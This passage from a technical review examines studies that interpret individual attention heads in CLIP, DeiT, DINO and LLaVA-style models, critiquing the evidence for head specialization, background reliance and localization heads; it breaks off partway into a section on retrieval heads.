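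Perhaps these heads reduce a signal that earlier layers have made too strong. Or the descriptions of the reading directions may be unreliable, since CLIP's final projection is meant for vectors at the end of the network. The researchers found slightly lower fidelity for reading directions. A simple test would be to feed the model pictures of yellow objects and measure what L23H8 adds.

### Do the same roles appear in other CLIP models?

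Gentile and colleagues found a color head in the small ViT-B/32 (L11H2) and another in the large ViT-H/14 (L31H13). ViT-H/14 also has heads for people, letters and locations. MobileCLIP-L/14, which was trained differently, has heads for numbers, locations and materials. The researchers conclude that specialized heads are a fundamental property of vision-language models.

The examples support a narrower claim, that similar roles can appear in CLIP models of different sizes. They include only eight heads from the three additional models, and the researchers don't say how many heads lack a counterpart. All the models also learned to match images with captions. If captions often mention colors, places and people, this shared task could explain why the roles recur, and the heads of a model trained without captions might have different roles.

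### Editing individual directions

Setting a singular value to zero removes one direction from a head and leaves the other 63 in place. Gentile and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, where CLIP relies too much on the background. They had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each direction's list of concepts referred to an outdoor background, and removed every direction that scored at least 3.

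| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions removed, chosen with SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The comparison with random directions shows that the descriptions identified parts of the heads that matter for this task. The evidence for removing directions instead of whole heads is weaker. The two edits differ by 2.6 points, and SITH's selection used instructions written for outdoor scenes, while the earlier selection covered location heads in general. Gandelsman and colleagues had also reached 72.9% by mean-ablating whole heads, compared with 68.0% here from setting heads to zero, so the method used to remove a head can matter more than the choice between heads and directions.

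Other edits had small effects. To make CLIP less likely to retrieve sexual or violent content, the researchers removed the directions most strongly related to it and reversed the moderately related ones. When the query was an unsafe image, the right safe text appeared among the first ten results in 40.4% of searches, up from 38.9%. When the query was unsafe text, the right safe image appeared in 29.5%, up from 29.3%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3% and 46.3%, although it started from OpenAI's version of CLIP. Either the descriptions missed many relevant directions or most of the information lies outside the edited weights, for example in the text encoder.

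The researchers also strengthened directions related to a classification task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on a flower dataset, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random changes lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. The gains suggest that the descriptions contain some useful information about each task, but they are too small to be strong evidence about individual labels.

### What changes during fine-tuning?

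Because SITH works on weights, it can compare a model before and after further training. Gentile and colleagues trained the value and output matrices of the last four layers on datasets of flowers, pets and birds. They used both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which requires the change in weights to be a matrix with few independent directions. The writing directions changed little with either method.

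They then applied SITH to the difference between the old and new matrices. GPT-5-mini judged the descriptions of most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task. The descriptions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" for the flower model, and "english bulldog" and "bordeaux mastiff" for the pet model.

This test was also generous, because a list of five texts counted as relevant to flowers if just one had anything to do with flowers or nature. The study doesn't report how often the original model's directions would pass, so the majority is hard to interpret.

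Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing directions and adds few new ones. If it changed only the strengths, from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma'_i$, the difference would be

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (\sigma'_i - \sigma_i)\, v_i u_i^{\top}$$

with the same directions as before. Comparing the directions of $\Delta W$ with the original ones would test the conclusion directly. The stability of the full matrix is weaker evidence, because a small update leaves the strongest directions almost unchanged even if everything in the update is new.

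### What the weights leave out

The singular values rank the directions a head could write, but a direction's contribution on real images also depends on the vectors that enter the head, as the formula for $h$ shows. If no image produces a vector with a large component along $u_1$, the first direction has little effect however large $\sigma_1$ is. If every image produces the same component, the head adds a constant that doesn't help to tell images apart. TextSpan would ignore that constant, whereas SITH could rank the direction first.

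SITH also leaves out the attention weights $a_j$, because it doesn't analyze the query and key matrices. It may show that a head carries information about color, but not whether that information comes from the main object or the background. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge both dependencies and leave the query and key matrices to future work.

Running the model on images would fill this gap. For each direction, one could measure how much the term $\sigma_i \sum_j a_j \langle u_i, x_j \rangle$ varies across a dataset, then rank the directions by this variation to see which ones matter in practice. The descriptions of the directions would still come from the weights.

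### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet-based CLIP

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* splits heads differently from SITH, by pairing each with individual neurons. The ResNet models it studies have only one attention layer, which combines the image positions into a single vector.

In the RN50x16 model, this layer has 48 heads. According to the study, CLIP learns far more concepts than that, so each head has to represent several. TextSpan's descriptions of head 35, for example, begin with "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". The number of heads can't fully explain this mixing, though, since the last four layers of a ViT-B model also contain 48 heads, and many of those have a recognizable theme. Part of the reason may be that a ResNet has no earlier attention layers to handle some of the concepts.

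The final convolutional block produces the output of many neurons at each image position. Let $z_i^n(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$ for image $I$, let $a_i^h(I)$ be head $h$'s attention to that position, and let $w^{n,h}$ be the row of the head's value-output matrix that belongs to the neuron. The contribution of the pair to the image vector is

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big( \sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I) \Big)\, w^{n,h}$$

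The part in brackets is a single number, so the image changes only how much of $w^{n,h}$ the pair adds. Each of SITH's terms is also a number that depends on the image times a fixed direction, but SITH finds its reading directions by singular value decomposition, while here each neuron serves as a reading direction.

The study estimated the direction of each pair from 1,000 ImageNet images and compared it with the directions of whole neurons, whose contributions sum over all heads.

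| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7 | 73.3 |

The formula guarantees that the pairs are one-dimensional, though the study presents this as a finding. The direction is a row of the weight matrix, so finding it requires no images. The results for whole neurons are more informative. They show that different heads send the same neuron's signal in different directions, and that CLIP loses accuracy if a single direction replaces them all.

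Finding out which pairs matter still requires images. The study ranked the roughly 147,000 pairs in RN50x16 by the size of their largest contributions. Keeping the top 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. The important contributions therefore come from a small share of the pairs, so describing those pairs is more practical than the total suggests.

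Describing a pair in words works less well. The study approximated each direction with a sum of up to 64 common English words, which preserved accuracy better than the same procedure did for neurons. But the words may not fully describe the images a pair responds to. For example, neuron 624 responds most to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The strongest words for that pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative coefficient) and "grizzlies". When tested directly, the phrase "butterfly clothing" matches the direction much less well than "butterfly" does.

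To find other specialized pairs, the study chose six neurons at random from thirty that closely matched a word. ChatGPT then compared the images for each neuron and its pairs, and a person inspected about five pairs per neuron. Each of the six neurons had several pairs with narrower themes, such as the butterfly clothing. Because the search targeted such pairs, it doesn't show how common they are.

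To compare pairs with neurons more broadly, the study measured how similar the top ten images were to one another for each pair and each neuron. Far more pairs than neurons had closely related images, but with 48 heads, there are also 48 times as many pairs as neurons. Comparing proportions would therefore be fairer than comparing counts.

Segmentation, the task of assigning each part of an image to a class, gives a rough test of how useful individual pairs are. The method combined the neuron and head maps from the pairs closest to each class name. On the PASCAL Context dataset, the average overlap with the correct regions was 26.2%, against 24.7% for head maps alone and 16.5% for neuron maps alone. The best earlier method for these ResNet models reached 22.8%. But reaching 26.2% required 20,000 pairs per class, and with only 100 the overlap fell to 20.0%. The pairs whose directions best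 match a word evidently contain only part of CLIP's information about where the object is.

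## How are heads labeled in vision transformers that have no text encoder?

Researchers can compare a CLIP head with captions because CLIP maps images and text into the same space. Many vision transformers have no such shared space. DeiT learned to classify ImageNet photos from their labels, and DINO learned from the photos alone. Either model's final vector is still a sum with one term per head, but neither model maps text into the same space as those terms.

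In a classifier like DeiT, ImageNet's 1,000 classes can serve as labels. The last layer contains one vector for each class, and one can compare a head's contribution with these vectors. Joseph used such a classifier to label individual patches in an ordinary vision transformer. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labeled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet, although training had required only one class per image. But it also labeled the center of a green apple as a bagel. ImageNet's classes don't include "red" or "round", so they can't be used to label a color head or a shape head, and DINO has no class vectors at all.

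### Splitting up different architectures

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) mapped each head's contribution into CLIP's space, where they could compare it with text. They studied DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, with CLIP for comparison.

The formula for splitting CLIP's image vector doesn't fit all of these models. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighboring patches between stages, while MaxViT combines convolutions with two kinds of restricted attention. Instead of deriving a formula for each model, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a procedure called RepDecompose, which works backward through the operations that produced the final vector:

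1. At an addition, it follows both inputs and keeps their terms separate.
2. At a linear operation, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, it applies the operation to each term.
3. At a nonlinear operation, it stops and keeps the output as one term.

The procedure treats layer normalization as linear, as the CLIP decomposition does. It also stops at the input of each head and MLP, so it finds only direct contributions.

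The researchers tested which layers matter by replacing the layers' contributions with their averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after a few layers were replaced. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when its last four layers were replaced. The researchers suggest that models trained on ImageNet store the same useful information in many layers, but the comparison includes only two other models.

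They then analyzed the later layers in detail. DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 each had 65 components in these layers, which matches the 60 heads and five MLPs in the last five layers. Swin had 134 and MaxViT had 156.

### Mapping contributions into CLIP's space

Let $c_i$ be the contribution of component $i$ and $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ the vector that CLIP gives the same image. The researchers trained a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimizing

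$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \rVert_F$$

The first term makes the sum of the mapped contributions point in the same direction as CLIP's vector. It requires images but no labels. The second term penalizes maps that stretch some directions more than others.

Without that penalty, the map could change a head's apparent role. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 along a shape direction and by 1 along a texture direction. A map that stretched the texture direction tenfold would make the head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore want the longer of two vectors to stay longer after mapping, whether the vectors come from the same component or different ones. They prove that this requires $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$, with the same constant $k$ for every component, a condition that training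 enforces only approximately. A map that meets it can only rotate or reflect the vectors and scale them all equally.

They tested the method, called CompAlign, on DeiT, using DeiT's own class vectors as a reference. For each component, they ran TextSpan on the original contributions with these class vectors, and on the mapped contributions with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names. They then counted how many of the top ten names matched.

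| Mapping method for DeiT | Share of exact matches | Average cosine distance from CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would overlap by about 1%, so all three methods do much better than chance, but the best one recovers fewer than two names in ten. In the printed example, the original list is mostly furniture and rooms, such as "wardrobe", "desk" and "bathtub". The mapped list keeps "bathtub" and "dining table" but adds "red wolf", "snorkel" and "Norwich Terrier". A reader would probably label the component "indoor scenes" from the original list but might call it mixed from the mapped one.

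Exact matching is a strict test, because "filing cabinet" in place of "medicine cabinet" counts as a failure. DeiT and CLIP may also represent the same class differently, so even a perfect map might not reproduce the list. Still, a single mapped description is weaker evidence about a DeiT head than a TextSpan description is about a CLIP head.

### Scores instead of labels

Balasubramanian and colleagues don't give each head one label. They score every component for every property, using a few phrases to define each one. For pattern, these are "spotted pattern", "striped pattern", "polka dot pattern", "plain pattern" and "checkered pattern". Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be perpendicular directions that span the phrases' text vectors. The score of component $i$ for property $p$ is

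$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big(\langle b_m, f_i(c_i)\rangle,\; \big\langle b_m, \textstyle\sum_j f_j(c_j)\big\rangle\Big)$$

with each correlation taken over a set of images. A component scores high for pattern if its output rises and falls along these directions together with the whole image vector.

To check the scores, the researchers measured how closely each component's match with a phrase followed CLIP's own match with it across images. They ranked the components by this measure and by the scores, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for DeiT, 0.72 for DINO, 0.70 for DINOv2, 0.80 for Swin and 0.85 for MaxViT. The correlation for location was between 0.82 and 0.91 in every model, but for shape it was only 0.51 in DINOv2. However, both rankings use the mapped contributions, so they could agree even if a component was mapped to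 the wrong meaning.

Based on the scores, properties appear to be spread over many components. In searches for forests and beaches, a large share of DeiT's components returned suitable images. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded weakly to every property, but groups of them worked well. The weak responses may be partly because these two models have more components, and dividing the same vector into more terms leaves less in each.

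CLIP seems to divide properties among its heads more cleanly than the other models do, since about a third of the late heads in ViT-L/14 have five descriptions that share a theme. But Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report a similar count for the other models, and errors in the map would make heads look more mixed than they are. The models may therefore be more similar in how they work than in how easily their heads can be labeled.

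### Could the map import CLIP's concepts?

A map from a head's output to CLIP's space could mislabel the head, because the map is trained to predict CLIP's vector from whatever information the head has. Suppose a DeiT head recognizes bookshops, and CLIP's vectors for bookshops also have a strong "written text" component. The map may send the head's output partly toward "written text", even if the head can't detect writing in other images. One could test this by showing the model letters on a blank background.

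Training also checks only the sum of the mapped contributions. Suppose two heads write the same signal whenever a dog is present, and CLIP represents these photos with equal amounts of "dog" and "outdoors". One map could turn the first head's signal into "dog", and the other could turn the second head's signal into "outdoors". Swapping the two maps would give the same sum, and so would two maps that each send the signal halfway between "dog" and "outdoors". All three solutions satisfy the constraint on stretching but give the heads different labels. This ambiguity is a particular concern for models that store the same information in many places.

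Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that the specialization doesn't come from CLIP. They used the map into CLIP's space only to choose components with a high score for one property and lower scores for the rest. They then used those components' unmapped outputs to search for similar images. For a handbag with a leopard print, pattern components from DeiT or another model could retrieve leopards, while fabric components retrieved other glossy bags. CLIP can't have created this difference, because the search didn't use CLIP's space. But the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image and judged the results by eye, so the examples don't show how often this works.

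Removing components also tests them in the original model. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, the researchers averaged out the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. The last column, calculated from their results, again shows the average gap in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average effect of the background (points) |
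|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 17.8 → 12.9 |

The background mattered less in every model after the removal, so the location scores must pick up something real. DINO's background effect fell by a larger share than CLIP's, which suggests that models trained without text can also have removable location components. The smaller changes in Swin and MaxViT are hard to compare, because ten components are only 6% to 7% of the total in these models but about 15% in DeiT or DINO. The researchers don't report results for removing random components, though doing so had improved worst-group accuracy somewhat in CLIP.

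### Labels from attention patterns

Heads can also be sorted by where they attend, which requires no text. Prisma, the software project that Joseph leads, includes a viewer for this purpose. In a vision transformer with 49 patches and a class token, she found that first-layer heads had geometric attention patterns, and she named three of the heads the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. "Modulus" probably refers to columns, because if the patches of a 7 × 7 grid are numbered row by row, those in the same column have the same remainder after division by 7.

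These patterns suggest that the model learned the grid's layout from data, but Joseph describes the results as preliminary. The patterns show only where the heads attend, whereas TextSpan describes what heads output.

A position pattern can also be mistaken for a content pattern. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a model for chest X-rays in which head L8H10 put 34.6% of its attention on annotation marks in 62% of clinical images. Such marks often appear near the corners, so the head might have been attending to corners regardless of what they contained. When the study altered the images to test this, corner attention fell in 158 of 200 cases. The study attributes the effect to the marks themselves rather than their brightness.

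Yet the effect of removing L8H10 did not differ measurably between images with and without marks, in this model or in a second X-ray classifier. The attention label seems correct, but it doesn't show that the head affects the diagnosis.

Heads in a model like DINOv2 may overlap more than their number suggests. In one example from *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), every DINOv2 head attended at least partly to a box behind some donuts. After training with extra losses that encouraged heads to specialize by region, some heads focused on individual donuts and another on the box. One picture can't show how general this clearer division is.

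### Scoring reliance on the background

CIGMA, the method by Maliha and Hougen for finding heads that rely on the background, needs only a model's class probabilities, so it could be applied to DeiT directly or to DINO with an added classifier. So far, they have tested it on three vision-language models.

For each image, CIGMA first finds a mask covering 35% of the pixels that preserves the model's prediction when the rest of the image becomes a uniform color. It treats these pixels as the foreground. Let $q$ be the original class probabilities, $q_{-\text{fg}}$ those without the foreground and $q_{-\text{bg}}$ those without the background. Using Jensen–Shannon divergence, the method computes

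$$\mathrm{FIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{-\text{fg}}), \qquad \mathrm{BIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{-\text{bg}}), \qquad \mathrm{BIR} = \frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG} + \mathrm{BIG}}$$

FIG and BIG measure the information gained from the foreground and the background, and BIR is the background's share. A head's score is the average drop in BIG when the method sets that head to zero:

$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{BIG}_i - \mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)}\right)$$

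Maliha and Hougen report that removing the 16 highest-scoring heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet by 7.6 to 24.8 points and reduced background reliance by 79.5% to 88.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy in InternVL2-26B rose from 68.9% to 86.2%. The rankings were stable, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between runs on different sets of images.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, the mask may not follow the object, because CIGMA selects whichever pixels preserve the prediction. If a model recognizes ducks by the water around them, the water may end up in the "foreground", and the measure would miss heads that carry information about water. Second, a head can score high because removing it damages the model so much that the class probabilities become nearly uniform with or without the background, which reduces BIG to almost zero.

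The results by layer are also puzzling. Removing only the selected heads in the early, middle or late layers lowered accuracy by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points, respectively, but removing all of them together raised it by at least 7.6. Maliha and Hougen don't explain this difference. They also describe the selected heads as concentrated in the middle layers, but four are in layers 1–4 and eight are in layers 5–12, an average of one per layer in both groups.

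### Object heads and background heads

Human-drawn outlines avoid the problem with CIGMA's masks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, used outlines from the COCO dataset to test whether heads favor objects or backgrounds. For each head $h$, they added up the attention that patch $j$ receives from all other positions and itself, $r_h(j) = \sum_i a_{ij}$. They then computed the probability that a random object patch $j^+$ receives more than a random background patch $j^-$, with ties counting half:

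$$A_h = \Pr\big(r_h(j^+) > r_h(j^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(r_h(j^+) = r_h(j^-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(A_h,\, 1 - A_h)$$

An object head with $A_h = 0.8$ and a background head with $A_h = 0.2$ both score 0.8, while a head with no preference has an $A_h$ of 0.5. The SHS-Index (Semantic Head Specialization) is the average score over images, layers and heads.

He and colleagues studied why vision encoders perform worse when attention is restricted to windows to save computation. They trained two 32-layer encoders that differed only in this respect. One let every patch attend to every other, while the other limited attention in 28 layers to separate windows of 64 patches. The SHS-Index was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with windows. Existing models showed a similar difference.

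| Encoder | Attention | SHS-Index |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | Full | 0.642 |
| SigLIP2-so400m | Full | 0.638 |
| DINOv2-L | Full | 0.626 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Full | 0.626 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Mostly windows | 0.586 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mostly windows | 0.585 |

Across 16 models, the lowest score with full attention was 0.610 and the highest with windowed attention was 0.586. This gap is limited evidence about the effect of windows, because four of the five windowed models use the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design and the fifth has an encoder of the same size. The two DINO models were trained without text but scored about as high as SigLIP2, which was trained with it, so heads can come to favor objects or backgrounds without captions.

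The preference is modest on average, and the index may overstate it. Because the index takes the maximum for each image separately, a head with $A_h = 0.7$ on one image and 0.3 on the next would average 0.7 despite having no consistent preference. He and colleagues do report that heads keep the same preference across the images they analyzed. But photographed objects are often near the center, so a head that always attends to the center would also look like an object head. Scoring each attention map against the outline from a different image would show how much of the preference is due to position alone.

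Overlapping windows that slide along the sequence of patches raised the index from 0.577 to 0.588, and ordering the patches row by row raised it further to 0.600. The final design, Ariadne, alternates between rows and columns. It scored 0.602 on the index and came within 0.52 points of full attention on 20 image tasks, with 6.5 times less computation for attention.

Across eight designs, the SHS-Index had a correlation of 0.858 with average performance on 22 tasks after 8,000 training steps, but only 0.66 after 10,000. The average distance over which heads attend predicted performance on the image tasks almost as well as the SHS-Index did (rank correlations of 0.833 and 0.857, respectively). The benefit may therefore come from access to distant patches, with specialization as a side effect.

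Removing heads provides little evidence that individual heads have distinct roles. In the full-attention model, removing the eight heads that He and colleagues call high-SHS lowered scores by 1.25 points on average, compared with 1.07 for the eight low-SHS heads. They selected the heads by $A_h$, so the second group may consist of background specialists instead of unspecialized heads. Removing all 16 lowered the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, by 16.7 points. The researchers take this as evidence that specialization matters collectively. But each layer has exactly 16 heads, so the test may have removed all attention from the middle layers, which would probably hurt performance whether or not the heads had specialized.

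## Which heads in a vision-language model locate what the words refer to?

A vision encoder doesn't receive the question, so its heads can favor objects over background but can't pick out the object the question is about. Kang and colleagues (CVPR 2025) therefore searched the language model for localization heads, which attend to whatever a phrase describes. Using the attention maps of three heads, they could draw a box around the object about as accurately as some models trained for that purpose.

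### How the search works

The search uses RefCOCO, a dataset of photos in which each short phrase, such as "third from right", refers to one object. For each head, Kang and colleagues recorded the attention from the last token of the phrase to every image token. Only the last token can draw on the whole phrase. They left out the first two layers, because early layers work differently from the rest. The search then has four steps:

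1. Add up each head's attention to the image. If $a_i$ is the weight on image token $i$ and there are $P^2$ image tokens, the attention sum is $S = \sum_{i=1}^{P^2} a_i$. Heads with a low sum drop out.
2. Measure how scattered each remaining head's attention map is, using spatial entropy.
3. Mark the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy for this image and phrase.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 random pairs from the RefCOCO training set and count how often each head is among the ten. This is the head's selection frequency.

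To set the threshold for the attention sum, Kang and colleagues sorted the heads by average sum and used the point where the curve bends most sharply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B this point is 0.24, so a head passes if at least 24% of its attention goes to the image. Most heads have low sums, even though the 576 image tokens far outnumber the words of a short phrase.

L14H24 was selected most often in LLaVA-1.5-7B, followed by L14H13. In the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads, the top three were L15H39, L16H30 and L7H2. The top three stayed the same when the researchers tried other thresholds or marked between 1 and 14 heads per pair instead of 10.

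None of these steps uses the object's true location. The main evidence that the heads follow the phrase comes from a later check of the ranking, in which Kang and colleagues compared each head's map with the object's true outline. The maps of heads that were selected more often overlapped more with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

### What spatial entropy measures

To compute spatial entropy for LLaVA-1.5, one arranges the 576 weights in a 24 × 24 grid and marks every patch whose weight is above the average. Marked patches that touch, even diagonally, form a cluster. If cluster $c$ contains $n_c$ patches and there are $N$ clusters, the entropy is

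$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{N} p_c \ln p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{n_c}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k}$$

Suppose a head's map has 16 marked patches.

| Clusters | Calculation | Spatial entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 patches | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| One of 12 and one of 4 | −0.75 × ln 0.75 − 0.25 × ln 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Four of 4 patches each | −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 | 1.39 |

Kang and colleagues write that the measure runs from 0 to 1, but the last example shows that the formula can give values above 1. This doesn't affect the search, which only compares heads with one another.

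A low value means only that the marked patches are connected, and they may still miss the right object. A cluster that fills half the image scores 0, and so does a single patch of empty sky. A head might attend to that patch because it is an attention sink, a token that attracts attention whatever the question.

### From three maps to a box and a mask

Once the search has ranked a model's heads, the top three can locate an object in a new image. The method smooths each head's attention map to reduce stray peaks, adds the three maps patch by patch and keeps the patches with above-average values. It then encloses these patches in convex hulls, the smallest shapes without dents that contain them, and draws a tight rectangle around the largest hull. Smoothing helps only a little, raising LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on RefCOCO from 85.5% to 87.2%.

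Kang and colleagues give the box to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate image segmentation model, to get an outline of the object. The segmentation scores therefore depend on both how well the heads locate the object and how well SAM outlines it.

A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. This tolerance suits the method because each cell of the attention map is 14 pixels wide, so the edges of the box can only be approximate. The table shows accuracy on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related datasets. Phrases in RefCOCOg, one of the related datasets, average 8.4 words, compared with 3.6 in RefCOCO.

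| Method | Fine-tuned to locate objects? | RefCOCO (%) | RefCOCO+ (%) | RefCOCOg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Ferret-13B | Yes | 89.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| Shikra-13B | Yes | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | No | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Three heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | No | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |

The three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B came within 0.6 points of Shikra-13B on RefCOCO and beat it on RefCOCOg. They also beat GroundVLP, the strongest earlier training-free method in the comparison, by 22.2 points on RefCOCO. But GroundVLP did better than the heads of the two smallest models on RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

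The results for segmentation were similar. Kang and colleagues computed scores by dividing the total overlap between predicted and correct masks across all images by their total combined area. On RefCOCO, the heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B together with SAM scored 76.1, compared with 35.2 for the best earlier training-free method and 73.4 for LISA-13B, a model fine-tuned to produce masks. PSALM, the best fine-tuned model in the comparison, scored 83.6. ReasonSeg is a harder benchmark whose queries describe objects indirectly, for example by what people use them for. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 60.5 on its validation set and 49.9 on its test set, while LISA-13B scored 60.3 and 50.8.

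"Training-free" means that Kang and colleagues trained nothing for this task. The models may still have learned about locations earlier. Kang and colleagues think this is likely for LLaVA and most similar models, possibly because their training data included box coordinates.

Maps from three heads also don't always capture all the information about location. F-LMM, an earlier method, trains a decoder to turn the attention maps of all heads into a mask. With DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, it scored 75.0 on RefCOCO segmentation, compared with 56.3 for three heads and SAM. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were much closer, at 75.2 and 74.2. Much of the information about location in the smaller model may be spread over other heads, although the trained decoder may also be better at correcting poor maps.

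### Why a fixed set of heads works better

Kang and colleagues tested each part of their method on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They compared using a fixed set of three heads for every image with choosing the three best-scoring heads for each image.

| Criterion | Fixed set, accuracy on RefCOCO (%) | Heads chosen per image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
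| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Neither criterion is enough on its own, because a head can give most of its attention to the image but spread it all over. It can also give the image almost no attention and still have its few above-average patches form a single cluster.

Even with both criteria, choosing heads separately for each image lowers the score by nearly 20 points. For example, one head might form a compact cluster around the right object in 80% of images, while 20 others each form one somewhere irrelevant in 5% of images. If those 20 heads err independently, at least one of them has an irrelevant cluster in 64% of images (1 − 0.95²⁰), and that cluster may well be tighter than the one on the object. A search over single images would then often pick the wrong head. Over 1,000 images, the reliable head is easy to identify because it forms a compact cluster in about 800 of them, while each of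 the others does so in about 50.

Selection frequency doesn't ensure that the heads follow the text, although Kang and colleagues say it does. A head that attended to the same corner patch in every image would have an entropy of 0 every time and could reach the top of the ranking. The overlap with true outlines shows that the top heads aren't like this, but anyone who applies the search to a new model should repeat that check.

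Segmentation also depends on how many heads are used. Averaged over ten models, the score was 64.5 with one head, 66.0 with two and 67.1 with three. It barely changed with four heads but dropped to 58.9 with five, and the fifth head lowered the score in every model. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra heads add noise or redundancy. The way the method draws boxes probably makes this worse, since a few stray patches next to the object can enlarge the hull and the rectangle around it.

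### Does the model need these heads?

Experiments by Kang and colleagues show that a few attention maps are enough for a person to find the object the words refer to. The paper's title states that a vision-language model "only needs a few attention heads" for visual grounding, but the experiments don't show that the model uses those heads to answer questions, because Kang and colleagues never removed them.

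When Kang and colleagues asked the models directly for the object's coordinates on RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-13B was right 5.3% of the time, whereas the attention maps of its three heads gave the correct box in 84.3% of cases. The model evidently doesn't convert the locations in these maps into coordinates. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may give "only indirect support" when the model generates text normally. The heads could still matter for other answers, since describing a cup requires information from the right patches but no coordinates.

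The researchers also use the maps to explain failures. When the phrase referred to the third banana from the right, L15H39 attended to both the third and the fourth. But the localization heads produced the wrong box here, so this example doesn't show whether the model's written answers depend on those heads.

Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, directly tested three grounding heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B by setting their output to zero. They found the heads with a version of Kang and colleagues' search that measures entropy over individual patches instead of clusters. They then asked the model whether a named part of a sketched object was on the left or the right. The margin in the table is the model's score for the correct word minus its score for the other.

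| Heads removed from LLaVA-1.5-13B | Accuracy (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 0.854 |
| Three grounding heads | 71.3 | 0.736 |
| Three other heads from the same layers | 69.5 | 0.844 |
| Three random heads | 70.1 | 0.854 |

Removing the grounding heads reduced the margin by 14%, over ten times as much as removing other heads from the same layers, so the grounding heads contribute to the answer. But accuracy didn't fall, so the model doesn't need them for this task. The test could show only a limited drop in accuracy, because always giving the more common answer would be right 58.6% of the time. A task that the model does well would be more informative.

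### Removing twenty heads instead of three

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used models that can write out box coordinates and do so accurately. This made it possible to measure grounding from the models' own answers. They scored each head by how much attention it gives to the patches inside the correct box while the model writes its answer:

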